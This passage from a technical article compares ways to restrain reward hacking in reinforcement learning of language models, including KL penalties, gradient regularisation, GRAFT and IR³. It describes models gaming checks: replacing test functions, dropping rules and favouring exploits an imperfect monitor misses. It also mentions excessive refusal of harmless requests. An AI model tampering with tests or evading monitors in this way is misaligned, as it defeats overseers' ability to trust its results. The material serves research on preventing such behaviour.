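Wong and colleagues also tried to slow the exploit by replacing the training problems with easier ones, 49% of which the model could already solve. Only six of ten runs hacked, and hacking started 70 steps later on average. To check whether the easier problems had only delayed hacking, they extended these runs from 400 steps to 800 and saw only minor changes in hacking and accuracy.

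Easier problems help because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If three of sixteen programs are correct and another one cheats, the cheating program gets an advantage of +1.73. If eight are correct and one cheats, it gets +0.88. Honest solutions get the same advantage as the cheating program, and there are more of them to reinforce. Easier problems protect more directly than the KL penalty because they shrink the exploit's advantage, while the penalty resists all change.

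The evidence that it lasts is modest. If difficulty made no difference, a split as uneven as ten out of ten against six out of ten would arise by chance about 9% of the time, though the later start is much less likely to be chance. A run also counts as hacked only when cheating responses outnumber correct ones, which is harder to meet on easy problems. And the learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which normally falls towards zero by the planned end of a run. If the extra 400 steps continued at a very low rate, the policy could change little during them.

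#### Planted loopholes and small models

The researchers left the LeetCode loophole open on purpose. It works the same way on every problem, and the prompt includes the name of the function to replace, so the habit of exploiting it spreads unusually easily. A mix of different flaws might be harder to exploit. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes such a case, with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Getting models to hack through reinforcement learning was harder than the research group expected. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models do not readily carry a tendency to hack from one coding problem to another. In its supervised fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily.

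So a training run can stay free of hacking for reasons other than the penalty. A test of the penalty needs matching runs without it that do hack, as the persona study had. Hacking is also easier to measure when researchers plant the loopholes, because they know what to count. A run on real tests could seem free of hacking only because nobody has recognised the exploit.

Both LeetCode studies used the same 4-billion-parameter model, trained only a small adapter, and switched off the model's reasoning mode. A larger model may know more exploits from the start. If one in ten of its responses cheated instead of one in a thousand, the break-even β would rise from 0.14 to 0.43. But a larger model would also solve more problems honestly, which would weaken the incentive to cheat, so these results can't simply be extrapolated to larger models. In June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that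 models learned to exploit graders with and without a KL penalty, and that their written reasoning matched their behaviour less well when the penalty was used.

#### Telling the two apart

Longer runs with more seeds would help, but a more direct test would start from a model that already cheats in about 5% of its responses, keep the original model as the reference, and train with the penalty on problems that the model can't solve honestly. If cheating falls back towards the original model's rate, the penalty prevents the exploit from taking over. If cheating grows, the penalty only delays it. If the result depends on the starting rate, the penalty holds cheating down only while it is below some level, which an unlucky run could exceed.

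It would also help to measure, at each checkpoint, the probability that the model goes on to define `run_tests()` when given a fixed set of unfinished solutions. Researchers can do this even before any sampled solution cheats. A steady rise on a logarithmic scale would warn them long before the first successful exploit appeared in a test. If the probability stayed flat over several thousand updates, that would be much better evidence of prevention than an exploit rate of 0.0% after 200 updates.

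## Adding other restraints against reward hacking

The KL penalty penalizes every change in the policy, whether it comes from an exploit or from useful learning. Two alternatives from earlier sections are similar to it. A chi-squared penalty penalizes a rare response becoming common more heavily than KL does, and the persona study measures the KL without the training prompt. Other methods restrain other things, such as the sharpness of the optimum, the weights that learn from an exploit, or the reward itself.

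### Steering training towards flat optima

An LLM judge may give a wrong answer full marks because its brackets are arranged in a particular way, and the score may drop sharply if the arrangement changes slightly. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that hacked responses often sit on sharp reward peaks like this one. Their method, gradient regularisation, penalises the squared size of the gradient, which steers training towards flatter optima.

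The argument has three steps. First, a penalty on the gradient favours weights where small changes hardly affect the reward. Second, small changes in the responses should then hardly affect the reward either. Third, if two nearly identical responses do get very different scores, the scores must be wrong, because their true quality can't differ much.

The last step gives a lower limit on the reward model's error. A reward gap of 3 corresponds to a predicted 95% chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring response. Suppose the true gap between two such similar responses is at most 0.5, which corresponds to a chance of at most 62%. If 10% of the policy's response pairs are like this, the reward model's average prediction loss exceeds the true reward's by at least 2 × (0.95 − 0.62)² × 0.1, or about 0.02.

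To penalise the gradient cheaply, Ackermann and colleagues use a finite difference. With g(θ) as the gradient of the loss, the update is

extra push = [ g(θ + ε × g(θ)) − g(θ) ] / ε

new θ = θ − η × g(θ) − η × (γ/2) × extra push

Here η is the learning rate, γ the strength of the regularisation and ε the size of a trial step (not the clipping range). The trial step moves the weights towards a higher loss, and the code measures how much this changes the gradient. For a loss of ½hθ² at θ = 1, the gradient is h and the extra push is h². An optimum ten times as sharp therefore produces ten times the gradient but a hundred times the extra push.

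The second gradient uses the same responses as the first. Computing it raised the update time in the mathematics runs from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so each step became about 1% longer. The method needs no reference model.

#### Why reference resets may help

Ackermann and colleagues also offer a new explanation for why reference resets work. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger reward model as the gold judge. In a run with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gradient spiked after each reset while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, as did the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's error on the policy's own summaries. If each stage of training continues after the reward levels off, the next stage starts from a policy whose summaries the reward model scores more accurately.

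The gold judge compared the trained models' summaries with reference summaries:

| Model | Win rate, fixed KL reference | Win rate, resets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

If every stage reached its optimum, resets would be equivalent to using a smaller β. But no fixed β matched the resets on the smaller Pythia model, so the training path seems to matter too. The fall in both gradient and error fits the flatness explanation, though the two could share another cause. Resets also take many more training steps than explicit regularisation.

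#### Results against the KL penalty

The explicit method replaced the KL penalty in three kinds of training, all with Qwen2.5 models. The first used a reward model to score answers to general instructions, and its results below are win rates against reference answers. The other two used GSM8K, one with a rule-based reward for correctness and format, the other with a 1.5-billion-parameter model judging correctness.

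| Task | Model size | Before | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, rules | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rules | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
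| GSM8K, LLM judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, LLM judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The LLM judge was given the correct answer but still gave high scores to responses full of brackets and invented HTML tags. Without any restraint, the larger model ended far below its starting accuracy. The KL penalty prevented this drop, and gradient regularisation worked even better. Even with these restraints, both models remained well below the accuracy they reached when trained with rules instead of the judge, so the judge's flaws still did some harm.

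Comparing against the unrestrained run probably overstates the benefit of both methods on the judged task. The smaller model's accuracy peaked early in that run, so an early checkpoint would have done better than the final one. Early stopping can't explain the results on general instructions, because Ackermann and colleagues stopped every method early on that task. They also searched for the best strength of each method. But GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the results, so the win rates don't show whether the trained models exploited its biases.

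With a rule-based reward on the harder MATH problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.6% accuracy with gradient regularisation and 54.8% with plain GRPO. Without the regularisation, accuracy on the hardest group of questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest group kept rising. Ackermann and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking. I would call it uneven learning, since the reward still went to correct answers.

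#### Flat exploits

The theory assumes that actions are continuous and drawn from a normal distribution, with a measure of distance between them, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. It also assumes that true quality changes smoothly, which is doubtful in mathematics because changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

The theory also does not cover optima that are flat but wrong. Ackermann and colleagues warn that if the reward has such optima, their method could even encourage hacking, and a low gradient would be misleading. They saw no such case, but the LeetCode loophole looks like one. Almost any function named `run_tests()` passes, whatever else the program contains, so small changes in wording would rarely break the exploit. Nobody has tried gradient regularisation on that task.

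### Measuring drift inside the reward model

The outlier test of Miao and colleagues can also serve as a penalty during training. The lists of numbers behind it come from an information bottleneck in their reward model, InfoRM, whose training rewards each list for predicting human preferences and penalises it for keeping other information about the response. The penalty, called IBL, measures how far a response's list s lies from those of the model before reinforcement learning:

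distance = √[ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ]

where μ is the average list and Σ its covariance matrix. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts in standard deviations and allows for correlations. If two uncorrelated numbers have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a shift of 1 in the first gives a distance of 1, and the same shift in the second gives 10. Training then maximises the reward minus a constant times this distance.

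A policy can therefore change its wording freely as long as the list stays typical, whereas the KL penalty charges for every unlikely token. Miao and colleagues compared the two using PPO and the same InfoRM reward, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows how often responses from the model trained with IBL won and lost against those from the model trained with the KL penalty:

| Model | Helpfulness prompts (won, lost) | Harmlessness prompts (won, lost) |
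| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 57.0%, 13.0% | 30.0%, 24.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.7%, 15.9% | 33.3%, 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2%, 17.0% | 31.6%, 27.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 62.4%, 16.8% | 32.0%, 26.0% |

The advantage over the KL penalty is large on the helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM had already removed the visible hacking without any penalty, and small on the harmlessness prompts, where some hacking remained. So most of the gain seems to come from restricting useful learning less, rather than from preventing more hacking.

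IBL depends on the special reward model, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. It also can't be applied directly to unit tests, because a test program has no internal representation in which to measure distance.

### Confining exploits to removable weights

Developers often have a monitor that catches only some exploits. If they subtract reward whenever the monitor flags a response, the policy may learn the exploits that the monitor misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, propose a method called GRAFT to avoid this problem. It adapts gradient routing, a technique from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) that controls which data updates which weights.

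GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two sets of new neurons to every layer, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. Training then works as follows:

1. The policy generates responses with both adapters switched on, and the reward stays as it is.
2. If the monitor does not flag a response, both adapters learn from it.
3. If the monitor flags a response, only the forget adapter learns from it, with a doubled update.
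4. Alongside this, the retain adapter trains alone on "anchor" tasks, ideally ones without loopholes.
5. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

The doubling makes up for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without the doubling, flagged exploits would get weaker reinforcement than unflagged ones, so the monitor would implicitly penalize the exploits it flags.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Countdown-Code, where Qwen3-8B has to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The model returns a solution and the code that tests it, so it can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or swapping in an easier problem. After initial fine-tuning on example responses, the model cheated 4.7% of the time. The monitor detected only tests that always pass.

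With a reward penalty on flagged responses, the model stopped using such tests but removed the rule in about 26% of its responses. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, the full model cheated in up to 38% of its responses during training, but only 1.6% after the researchers deleted the forget adapter. On a version of the task that allows no cheating, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When both adapters learned from every response, the model still cheated in about 22% of its responses after one adapter was deleted, so the routing accounted for most of the reduction.

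Ward and colleagues suggest one reason the model did not learn the undetected exploits. Once the full model earns the reward through a detected exploit, it has little to gain from switching to an undetected one, so few of those appear in training. This explanation can't cover every case, because in some smaller tests the full model kept using undetected exploits and GRAFT still removed them.

#### The penalty in the small-model tests

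Ward and colleagues did not compare GRAFT against a KL penalty, and they set β to 0 in their Countdown-Code runs. But they used β = 0.05, the strength at which the LeetCode model did not cheat, in six toy tasks with the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2. They had designed these tasks to be easy to hack, and the model trained with standard GRPO learned to exploit the reward despite the penalty.

In one example, the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and using "indeed" or "actually" adds 0.1. Suppose the reference model uses such a word in 1% of its answers. Using one every time adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence, which at a β of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.23, more than the extra reward. But if every answer in a group is correct and only some contain one such word, dividing by the standard deviation turns the 0.1 gap in reward into a gap of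 at least 2 in advantage. A β of 0.05 can therefore fail to prevent reward hacking, even when the exploit barely raises the reward.

#### When GRAFT fails

If the full model cheats in every response, the retain adapter has no honest responses to learn from. Some useful skill may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed. If the forget adapter learns only the detected exploits, undetected ones may remain.

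These reinforcement learning tests used simple rules as monitors, and each task was a single response. In a larger test, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks. When a prompt told the models to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated on about 30%. That test used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, with one run per method. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a variant that needs no labelled exploits and suppressed about 63% of hacking.

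### Taking the reward apart after training

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from a model that has already learned to exploit its reward. Their first step runs the formula for the best policy backwards. If training has multiplied each response's probability by exp(r/β)/Z, then

r = β × log( trained probability / original probability ) + β × log Z

and the last term cancels between responses to the same prompt. To estimate r, they train a network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contains four responses from the original model. On Llama-2-7B policies trained with five known reward models, the estimate's average rank correlation with the real reward was 0.865.

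Next, Beigi and colleagues split the estimated reward into a sum of contributions using a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a model's internal activity with a few features from a large dictionary. They flag features that contribute unusually large amounts on known hacked responses. For a reward that favours long answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for redundant restatement and unnecessary caveats. They then either retrain the model with a reward that omits, penalises or caps these features, or fine-tune it on its own cleanest responses.

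The next table compares other methods with the version that penalises the features. The first two columns come from an experiment with a gold reward, and the last comes from one where the reward encouraged too much caution.

| Method | Gold score | Proxy score minus gold score | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO on the flawed reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.02 | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
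| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% |
| *IR³*, penalising the features | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

The comparison favours *IR³*, which uses about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking it has to remove, while the KL penalty uses none. The table also includes only one value of β. Because *IR³* needs labelled examples, it is most useful for repairing a model whose reward hacking people have already recognised. It also requires a second round of training.

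### Repairing the reward during training

All these methods leave the reward model's original flaw in place while the policy trains. A developer can instead retrain the reward model as the policy changes, as in iterative GRPO. If padded answers have been scoring too high, many of the policy's new responses will be padded, and retraining the reward model on accurate labels for those responses makes it score padding lower.

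DeepSeekMath reports two rounds of retraining the reward model, with most of the gain in the first. Each round also updated the reference model and added training, so the gain can't be credited to the new reward model alone. Ziegler and colleagues' earlier comparison is cleaner evidence that retraining helps, because it kept the original reference.

New labels take more work when people have to supply them. DeepSeekMath could label new solutions by checking their final answers, whereas a reward for helpfulness needs fresh human comparisons in every round. New labels also can't correct an error that the labelers share.

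When the reward is verifiable, the corresponding repair is to fix the tests. In the LeetCode task, a developer could run the real tests in a separate program that the model's answer cannot modify. Trying to replace the tests would then earn no reward, however likely the reference model was to do it.

Protecting only some of the tests from tampering has mixed effects. Ward and colleagues locked the tests on half of the Countdown-Code prompts and said so in those prompts. All the training methods then solved about the same share of problems on the clean version, whereas two of three earlier runs without any safeguard had collapsed. But a model can still learn to cheat on the prompts whose tests it can change. In a toy sorting task, only a subtle feature of the list marked the prompts where cheating earned nothing. The model tried to cheat on every prompt and never learned to sort.

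If the tests are fixed on a share f of the tasks and the model can't tell which ones, cheating succeeds 1 − f of the time. A model that solves 20% of the problems honestly therefore earns more by cheating unless at least 80% of the tasks are fixed.

### Choosing a restraint

| Method | What it constrains | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL penalty | Outputs, through token probabilities | Responses the reference would rarely write | A reference model and slower learning |
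| IBL | Outputs, through the reward model's representation | Responses unlike those the reward model can judge | A special reward model |
| Gradient regularisation | Updates | Exploits that a small change would break | A second gradient and two settings to tune |
| GRAFT | Parameters | Exploits that an imperfect monitor misses | A monitor, anchor tasks and possibly some lost skill |
| *IR³* | Reward, after training | Known bad habits in a finished model | Labelled exploits and more training |
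| Retraining the reward model | Reward, during training | A reward model that no longer fits the policy's responses | New labels in every round |
| Fixing tests | Reward, before or during training | Known loopholes | Time to audit and repair the tasks |

A developer can combine several of these restraints. For example, GRAFT's loss can already include a KL term, and gradient regularisation would work with repaired tests. Repairing the tests should come first when the reference model is more likely to cheat than to solve the problem, as on the hard coding problem from earlier, because no KL penalty changes those odds.

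The model would not learn to solve that problem even with a perfect test, because in almost every group all the answers would fail and give no reward signal.
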